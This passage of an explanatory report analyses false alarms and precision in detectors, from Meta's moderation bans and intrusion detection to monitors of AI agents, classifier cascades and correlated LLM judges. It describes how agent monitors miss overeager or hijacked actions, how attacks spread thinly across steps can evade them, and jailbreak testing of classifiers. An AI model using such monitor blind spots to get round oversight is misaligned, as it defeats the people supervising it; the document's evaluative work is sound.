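Some later results suggest that Meta found ways to reduce misses without making more mistakes. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, which it used to close gaps in enforcement. Overall precision on Facebook held at about 91%, as one would expect if Meta had become better at telling violating posts from permitted ones. However, Meta published no separate precision figure for nudity, so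 the average could hide an increase in wrongful nudity removals. False alarms can also rise without any gain in detection, as when the bug in late 2025 more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how Meta makes these estimates. People label a sample of the items Meta acted on. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the sample covers most but not all enforcement actions. The metric also covers only pieces of content, so it provides no error rate for banned accounts.

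### Wrongful bans for child sexual exploitation

Meta did not relax its approach to child sexual exploitation, where a missed post can mean that a child's abuse continues. It acted on 33.2 million pieces of this content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Meta can disable an account for a single violation, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions.

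During 2025, large numbers of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them under this policy. More than 500 users contacted the BBC to complain of wrongful bans, many of them accused of child exploitation. One of them, a former London teacher whom the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised. Meta banned him again hours after the BBC asked it about the case. He feared a visit from the police, with some reason, since Meta reports suspected exploitation to a US child-protection centre.

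Nobody outside Meta knows how many such bans were wrong. A petition about wrongful bans of all kinds had 36,000 signatures when the BBC reported on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that more than 60,000 users had signed a petition asking for human review by July 2026. Signatures are a poor measure of wrongful bans, because some signatories may have deserved their bans or never had one, and many wrongly banned people will never have come across a petition. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem. In July 2025, it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were right, more than 6,000 were mistakes.

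Appeals are an especially weak check on these bans. Ryan's first appeal failed even though a person reviewed it, and Meta overturned several other bans only after journalists asked about them. An appeals count would include such cases as confirmed violations until Meta reversed the bans. In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. If the reviewing model tends to misread the same pictures that the detector does, it will uphold those mistakes.

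Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Improving on both measures at once would mean the new tools are better at telling violations from permitted content, rather than just applying a different threshold. They would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human staff make, and some of those mistakes end in a permanent ban.

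Outside bodies have had little success in checking the bans. More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board eligible comments on its first account-ban case, and many of them described false accusations of child exploitation. The Board cannot hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. EU users can go to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, but MyJoyOnline reported that Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account-ban cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes platforms as "unable or unwilling" to provide this content. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that, in an earlier period, the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on. Some of those were default rulings for the user because the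 platform had sent nothing, so the proportion does not measure how often platforms were wrong.

A platform can also correctly detect prohibited content but ban the wrong person. Constantin describes how Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, Meta was right to remove it, and a more accurate image classifier would not have helped her.

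Meta banned people readily but did not always catch the clearest threats. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew. This was a different category of violation. The Board agreed with the eventual ban, but the delay left her exposed for what it called a prolonged period.

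The harm from a false alarm depends on the penalty as well as the threshold. YouTube usually withheld strikes when it removed videos without review in 2020, so an uploader whose video was wrongly removed lost the video but not the channel. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no intermediate penalty for the most serious violations of its rules, and suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating factors. Suspending an account pending review stops the spread of abusive material as quickly as a permanent ban does. Meta's process is supposed to work this way and make the ban permanent only if the user's appeal fails. An innocent user's protection therefore depends almost entirely on how well Meta reviews the appeal.

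## Rare threats: why most alarms are false even from an accurate detector

About nine in ten of Meta's removals are correct, partly because Meta has so much to remove. Successful break-ins to computer networks are much rarer than prohibited posts, and dangerous actions by AI agents probably are too. When threats are that rare, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms, because it examines so many harmless cases for every threat.

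### Precision and the base rate

Let p be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, Np are threats and N(1 − p) are harmless. The detector flags Npd of the threats and N(1 − p)f of the harmless cases. Dividing the flagged threats by all flagged cases gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. The odds form used earlier for suspicion scores works here too, with d / f as the likelihood ratio:

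odds that an alarm is true = (p / (1 − p)) × (d / f)

The hypothetical detector catches 80% of threats and falsely flags 5% of harmless cases, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 16. At the earlier base rate of 2%, about one alarm in four was true. If only one case in 100,000 is a threat, about one alarm in 6,250 is true.

Axelsson illustrates this with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result to 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. So someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

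When threats are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more threats does. Raising detection from 80% to 100% increases the odds that an alarm is true by only a quarter, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth increases them tenfold. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate must fall to about the fraction of cases that are threats multiplied by the detection rate.

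### Axelsson's 1 in 100,000

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to a small imaginary computer site, and the longer 2000 article used the same example. The site has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day its computers write about a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives 20 records in a million, or a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles all the alarms.

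Axelsson then treated every ten records as one event, so that the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision with perfect detection | Precision with 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

One officer could perhaps look into 100 alarms a day, but at most two of them would be real. Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about alarms well before false ones reached that level, extrapolating from research on power stations, ships and factories because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. To keep the officer's attention, the false-alarm rate therefore has to be near 1 in 100,000. Most alarms are real at that rate, but most would be false if it were ten times higher.

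In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve this while still catching at least half of intrusions. In test results available by 2000, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, but three came close to the target. These results may have made the detectors look better than they were. The most ambitious evaluation, for the US military research agency DARPA, used simulated traffic. Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic hardly changed between the training data and the test, so the detectors never encountered innocent behaviour that was new.

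### What counts as one event

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on the unit of activity the detector judges, and Axelsson admitted to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing that unit at ten records. Suppose the detector instead judges each user's whole day. With 24 users and two intrusions in different accounts, the base rate is 2 in 24, or about 8%. One false alarm a day among the other 22 users is a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. If the detector catches both intrusions, two of its three alarms are real, so precision is still 67%.

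A target of 1 false alarm in 22 user-days gives the officer the same three alarms as a target of 1 in 100,000 events, though it sounds far easier to meet. Each user's day contains about 4,200 events, and a 1-in-100,000 risk repeated 4,200 times adds up to about 4%. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless its unit is stated. It is safer to compare systems by the number of false alarms for each threat caught.

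Changing the unit can still change how well the detector works. A whole day of activity may reveal a pattern that no single event does, or it may hide ten suspicious records among tens of thousands of ordinary ones. A detector that runs only at the end of the day also can't stop an intrusion that morning.

The assumption of two intrusions a day is also questionable. Axelsson meant attempted intrusions, and a network can face thousands of attempts for every one that succeeds. His base rate could be far too low if failed attempts count as threats, or far too high if only successful ones do.

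### What security operations centres find

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and investigates alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million alerts from one such centre, at a supercomputing facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 active users. A single network-monitoring tool generated the alerts between 2018 and 2022. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in that period, roughly one every four months.

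For the last 20 months, the researchers worked out why the tool had raised each alert, as far as they could.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision was about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as threats, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Both figures describe the same alerts, so claiming that "99.99% of alerts are false" would be badly misleading.

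A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports an event with a legitimate explanation. About 2.7 million of them came from security testers working for the centre, and another 2.6 million reported failures in the logging system. Alerts that were wrong about what happened are in the unknown group, which may also include attacks the centre never noticed. The study therefore can't show how often the tool made this kind of error.

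The number of true alerts is also misleading, because 1,101 of the 1,114 came from one break-in. The other 13 came from two more attacks, so there were about 4.8 million alerts for every successful attack. An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts, but that left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

Despite all these alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks set off no relevant network alert. In all four, the attacker used an existing user's account. At a research centre whose users log in from around the world, an attacker with a stolen account can look like a colleague abroad. Network scanning caused most of the alerts about failed attempts, and lowering the threshold for detecting it would have done little to catch these attackers.

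The best-known figure for false alarms in security comes from one lead analyst, who told researchers that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real ranged from one in 100 to 50 in 200.

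When the researchers asked what analysts meant by a false positive, they found that the 99% were mostly benign triggers. One common example was a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it keeps raising alarms that nobody intends to act on. Other cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule matched the text it was written to match, but there was no attack or weakness.

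A better detector would still raise the Java alarms, as with OpenAI's red-team exercises, but a rule that took context into account could ignore the furniture. We can't tell from the interviews how common either kind of alarm is across the industry, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and most of the centres were European security firms.

More recent measurements are scarce. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing dataset with enough true and false alerts for its purposes. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) still relies on Axelsson for the arithmetic and on the Illinois study for the measurement, even though Yang and colleagues warn that one centre can't represent every centre. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) provides evidence about hardening. At the centre it studied, rules that matched a general characteristic of malicious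 behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload. Security staff believe that such rules catch more attacks.

High precision is possible in some settings. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The model received alerts that other tools had already raised, so it did not have to search through all the company's ordinary activity.

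### Why tests of AI monitors look better than deployment

The precision a detector achieves in a test holds only when attacks are as common as they were in that test. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

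The researchers then tested detectors at lower attack rates. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. In the benchmark that supplied the sessions, 44% are attacks, and at that rate the same detector would have a precision of about 76% with the same threshold.

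The false-alarm rate can also change between settings. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator whose agents do security work, for example, can expect more false alarms than a test on office tasks would suggest.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes an even larger gap, for a detector that looks for failed agent runs rather than attacks. In its test data, 87% of runs were failures, and precision was 97% or more. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, addresses this by calculating precision at a base rate similar to that in deployment.

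Small tests also can't measure the very low false-alarm rates that rare threats require. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at Uber. On a benchmark with 260 harmless tasks, it raised no false alarms and caught 67% of attacks. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless tasks in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them. With 10,000 harmless sessions a day, a 1.1% rate would produce about 110 false alarms daily.

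Uber has stronger evidence for a narrower task, stopping passwords and access keys from leaking. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 of 212 flagged credentials were real. Six mistakes in that many sessions is a false-alarm rate of the order that Axelsson asked for. Access keys are easier to detect because they often have a recognisable format, whereas a hijacked agent may use the same commands as one doing its job.

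### A million agent actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are dangerous. The company can choose between two settings for its monitor. One has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode with its second stage, and the other has the rates it published for auto mode without that stage.

| | Quieter setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
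| Detection rate | 83% | 93.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Threats caught a day | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| False alarms a day | 4,000 | 85,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1 in 480 | 1 in 9,100 |

The more sensitive setting catches about one more threat a day and raises 81,000 more false alarms, or about 78,000 for each extra threat caught. Its average is about 9,100 false alarms per threat caught, so a manager who looked only at that average would greatly underestimate how many false alarms each extra catch adds.

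If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the quieter setting would need about eight full-time reviewers and the sensitive one about 177. Under the cost rule, the sensitive setting is still better if a missed threat does more harm than 78,000 false alarms, which is plausible for a serious cyberattack but not for a deleted test file. The harm from each false alarm also depends on the response. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once and takes no human time.

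The figure of 78,000 is uncertain because the two settings differed by only five or six dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. The real difference in detection could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points, which would mean about 270,000 extra false alarms per extra threat caught, to 21 points, which would mean about 39,000.

### If threats are commoner or come in clusters

The number of extra false alarms per extra threat falls almost in proportion as threats become commoner.

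| Dangerous actions per million | Precision, quieter setting | Precision, sensitive setting | Extra false alarms per extra threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 78,000 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.1% | 7,800 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 1.1% | 780 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 10% | 77 |

The number of dangerous actions can also vary widely from day to day around an average of ten. Suppose the company has none on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. On the first 99 days every alarm is false, and the sensitive setting adds 81,000 of them a day without catching anything. On the hundredth day it catches 104 more threats, with 780 extra false alarms for each one. A company with good reason to think an attack is under way could therefore use the sensitive setting only for that day.

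Threats can also cluster within a session. Suppose the million actions come from 5,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and all ten dangerous actions happen in one hijacked session. The company needs to catch only one of the ten to discover the attack. If the monitor's errors were independent, the quieter setting would almost never miss all ten, so the sensitive setting would barely improve the chance of discovering the attack.

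A single alarm would still be a poor reason to investigate a session, since more than half of harmless sessions this long contain a false alarm at the quieter setting, and practically all do at the sensitive one. But the company could limit its reviews to sessions with five or more alarms. At the quieter setting, about seven harmless sessions a day would reach that number by chance, and the hijacked session would reach it more than 99% of the time. Reviewers would have about eight sessions to read instead of 4,000 separate alarms.

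These figures are too optimistic, however, because real errors are not independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One ambiguous remark from the user could lead it to approve all ten dangerous actions. False alarms can repeat in the same way when a harmless project repeatedly uses an unusual command. And an attacker who needs only one action, such as sending out a confidential file, would never set off five alarms.

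The break-in that caused 1,101 alerts in Illinois shows how much clustering can help. An attacker got into a database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, and the first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other computers. The server set off 1,100 alerts within four hours, while the average computer on the network set off 0.14 over the same length of time. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Counting alerts per computer could have made it stand out much sooner, but only because the attacker triggered so many. Yang and colleagues point out that no alert had caught the break-in itself, and that an attacker who then avoided conspicuous activity could have been difficult to detect.

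## Adding detectors and tripwires

After a missed threat, an operator can keep the existing detector's threshold and add a second detector that may catch what the first misses. If either detector alone can raise an alarm, a threat gets through only when both miss it, but the operator also gets false alarms from both. Whether the second detector is worth adding depends on the rule for combining the alarms and on how often the two detectors make the same mistakes.

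### Voting rules

Suppose an operator has n detectors, each with a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may raise the alarm, a harmless case passes only when all n detectors leave it alone, which has a probability of (1 − f)^n. The rates for the whole system are therefore:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

miss rate = m^n

When each detector's false alarm rate is small, the combined rate grows almost in proportion to the number of detectors. Ten independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless cases together flag 9.6% of them.

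If an alarm requires all n detectors to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to f^n and the miss rate rises to 1 − (1 − m)^n. Under a two-of-three rule, a false alarm happens only when at least two detectors wrongly flag the same harmless case, so the rate is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. The miss rate has the same formula with m in place of f. For detectors with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the rules give these results.

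| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 1% | 2% |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 0.01% |
| One-of-three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Adding an independent second detector reduces missed threats with far fewer false alarms than lowering a single detector's threshold. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the single detector's threshold until it misses only 1% of threats would raise its false-alarm rate to 10%, five times the one-of-two rate. Two-of-three voting produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the single detector, but the operator has to run three detectors on every case.

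The same formulas apply to tripwires. An operator who adds one after every incident slowly builds a one-of-n system. For example, twenty tripwires that each match 0.1% of harmless actions will together stop about 2% of them. A tripwire will also repeat the same mistake every time a harmless project uses a command that matches its rule.

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for oil platforms and chemical plants call an activation without a real demand a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish it from a spurious operation, in which a single component such as a sensor activates without cause. One spurious operation is enough to trip a system that needs only one of two components to activate, but not one that needs two of three.

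*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains the trade-off with two safety valves on the same pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, but both have to stay open in normal operation, so either can halt production by closing without cause. More generally, if k of n components are enough to trigger the safety function, then n − k + 1 of them must stay inactive to prevent a spurious trip.

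Spurious trips create safety risks as well as lost production. Restarting a plant is hazardous, and Ye warns that frequent trips lead operators to bypass the safety function. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. According to Ye, many safety engineers neglect this requirement because they are preoccupied with the chance that the system fails to act.

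### Repeated checks on the same agent

Checking one agent many times has the same effect as adding detectors under a one-of-n rule. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one wrong block is 18% in a session with 50 checked actions, 55% with 200, and 87% with 500. To keep wrong blocks to 1% of 200-action sessions, the rate would have to be about 0.005%.

Real sessions may not follow this curve. Anthropic reported that 10% of Gusto's sessions had at least one block. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, that would correspond to only about 26 checked actions per session. Either few of Gusto's actions reach the classifier in a typical session, or the blocks cluster in a minority of sessions. Clustering would make the tool much more annoying for some users, though most would be spared.

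Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a detector on agents that give in to pressure. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it scored every call to the model before the model wrote anything. At a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, it caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most benign episodes. This is roughly what one would expect, since 20 independent checks at 5% raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Adding a second check on the text did not solve the problem.

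Adding checks may also do little to improve detection. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) considers attacks made of steps that each look harmless. It proves that if a system sounds the alarm whenever any step looks suspicious, its detection rate can't exceed the total of the false-alarm rates for the individual steps plus a measure of how much each step of an attack differs statistically from an ordinary step. If the attack steps hardly differ from ordinary ones, the operator can catch more attacks only by accepting more false alarms. The limit doesn't apply to a monitor that evaluates the steps together.

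A monitor can also accumulate evidence over a whole run and limit the chance of a false alarm for the run as a whole. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step, the monitor adds a risk score to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. One odd step soon fades from the total, while a series of moderately odd steps builds up until the total crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, so that at most about 10% of such runs would ever trigger an alarm. The monitor then detected 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and falsely flagged 6.6% of successful ones. The failed runs were ordinary failures to finish a task, and an attacker who spread the work thinly over many steps might keep the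 total low.

Kumar and colleagues also found that more signals can make a detector slightly worse at separating failures from successes. When they scored completed runs, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 81% of the time with all fourteen of their signals and 83% of the time with a selected eight.

### Shared blind spots and shared triggers

The voting table depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. Ye's formula for the spurious trip rate of a two-of-three system includes a term for causes that affect several sensors at once:

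6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here λ is how often one sensor trips spuriously, T is the repair time and β is the share of spurious trips that have a common cause. Suppose each sensor trips spuriously once in ten years, repairs take a day and β is 10%. Independent spurious trips would then coincide about once in 7,500 years, but a common cause would trip the system once a century. Almost all the spurious trips that remain after voting would therefore come from common causes.

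Engineers have tended to underestimate the share of failures that have a common cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For fire and gas detectors, they suggested that 15% of dangerous failures have a common cause, compared with 7% in an earlier handbook. These were failures to act, which correspond to misses, and the share can differ for spurious trips. For example, Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck valve actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

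AI detectors have a worse version of the problem because many are language models with similar training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate logically, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Flagging dangerous actions is also a different task, so the results may not carry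 over.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two overseers make the same mistake. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share of threats that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The same formula works for false alarms. Using Kohli's correlation of 0.39 for both kinds of error considerably changes the two-detector rows of the voting table.

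| Rule | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, correlated | False-alarm rate, independent | False-alarm rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-two | 1% | 4.5% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 15.5% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Correlated errors make both rules perform more like a single detector. The one-of-two system misses more than four times as many threats as it would with independent detectors, because the two share blind spots, and the two-of-two system raises 40 times as many false alarms, because they share triggers. Adding a second detector is still better than lowering the threshold, but by a much smaller margin. Lowering a single detector's threshold to reach 4.5% misses would produce 2.8% false alarms, compared with 1.6% for the pair.

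An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. An operator who picks the two best models may therefore get two that miss similar things. But when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, mixing families helped surprisingly little. With one kind of probe reading the models' activations, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both overseers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. This is because two overseers' shared misses depend on how often each errs as well as on the correlation, so adding a model whose errors are less correlated but more frequent may not help.

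Some direct evidence also points to shared triggers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test of safety classifiers on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. When the prompts contained three such words instead of one, false alarms rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for the classifier Granite, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard. Two other classifiers raised no false alarms. The three affected classifiers may not have flagged the same prompts, but if the same words trigger them, agreement between them is weak evidence of an attack.

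Voting doesn't help against alarms that are technically correct but need no action. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish two kinds of false demand on a fire detection system: sunlight that a detector registers as fire, and a real flame from welding. Voting among detectors of different designs might filter out the alarm caused by sunlight, but not the one caused by welding, because all of them should detect the flame.

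### Cascades

In a cascade, a sensitive detector that takes little compute checks every case, and a more careful one re-examines only the cases the first one flags. When the second stage can cancel an alarm, the system behaves like a two-of-two vote, but the operator doesn't have to run the careful detector on every case. Adding such a stage can only reduce false alarms and increase misses, unless the operator also lowers the first stage's threshold.

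Auto mode is a cascade of this kind. Anthropic measured auto mode's misses on the 52 real actions described earlier, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

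The second stage cancelled about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms about overeager actions and 4% of those about leaks. The larger synthetic set makes it unlikely that the rise in misses is due only to the small sample of 52 real cases.

Both stages of auto mode read the same material and differ only in their final instruction. The second stage can reason more carefully, but if the material lacks the decisive fact, neither stage has it. Anthropic has also added a different kind of detector, a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool output for prompt injections. The probe widens the system's coverage, but its false alarms don't add to the number of wrong blocks because it only attaches a warning to the flagged text before the agent reads it.

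Anthropic's other cascade guards its chat models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38% for the original, and is harder to defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. Hired testers attacked each one, and the researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

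| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per million test queries | Share of production queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the previous generation for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. These rates also include justified refusals, so the false-alarm rates can be no higher and may be lower. The evidence on misses is weaker than it appears from the table, because testers made only about 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four vulnerabilities on average, with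 about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers' target questions and rewards also changed between versions.

Even with these reservations, the new system seems to have reduced both kinds of error. Judging by the table, the improvement came from the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the user's question. The previous generation checked the two separately. With this change, both the vulnerability rate and the refusal rate roughly halved. Splitting the work into a two-stage cascade, along with newer models and other optimisations, then made the system 5.4 times cheaper and left both rates almost unchanged.

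The final version uses a probe on the protected model's own activations as its first stage. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier, and the system refuses roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, so a strong signal from the probe can still lead to a refusal when the classifier is unsure.

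This works because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. When they set every combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the probe and a classifier together let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did. Gorbett and colleagues found no extra independence when both overseers were probes, so the benefit may come from mixing kinds of detector rather than from using probes. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

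Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false alarm, because the probe scores every token and one alarm stops the answer. The researchers smooth the scores over many tokens so that a single spike isn't enough to trigger an alarm. During training, they also heavily penalise confident alarms on harmless text.

The two systems' results differ partly because Anthropic used different baselines. It compared auto mode's full cascade with the cascade's first stage alone, and any cascade that can cancel alarms will lose some detection by that comparison. It compared the new weapons filter with an older system. If Anthropic had measured auto mode against an earlier single-stage classifier, or the weapons filter against its probe with every escalation treated as a refusal, the results might have looked much more alike.

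### When no detector has the decisive fact

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the outside test of auto mode that BestHub summarised. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test, partly because about 37% of all actions never reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figures. Anthropic estimated false alarms from its employees' everyday traffic, which presumably contains far fewer requests this vague.

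A November retest clarifies why the error rates were so high. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer versions of three coding agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The automatic checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and none was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files, and the benchmark's answer key would allow it to delete only that user's own files.

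The researchers then added a sentence stating the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
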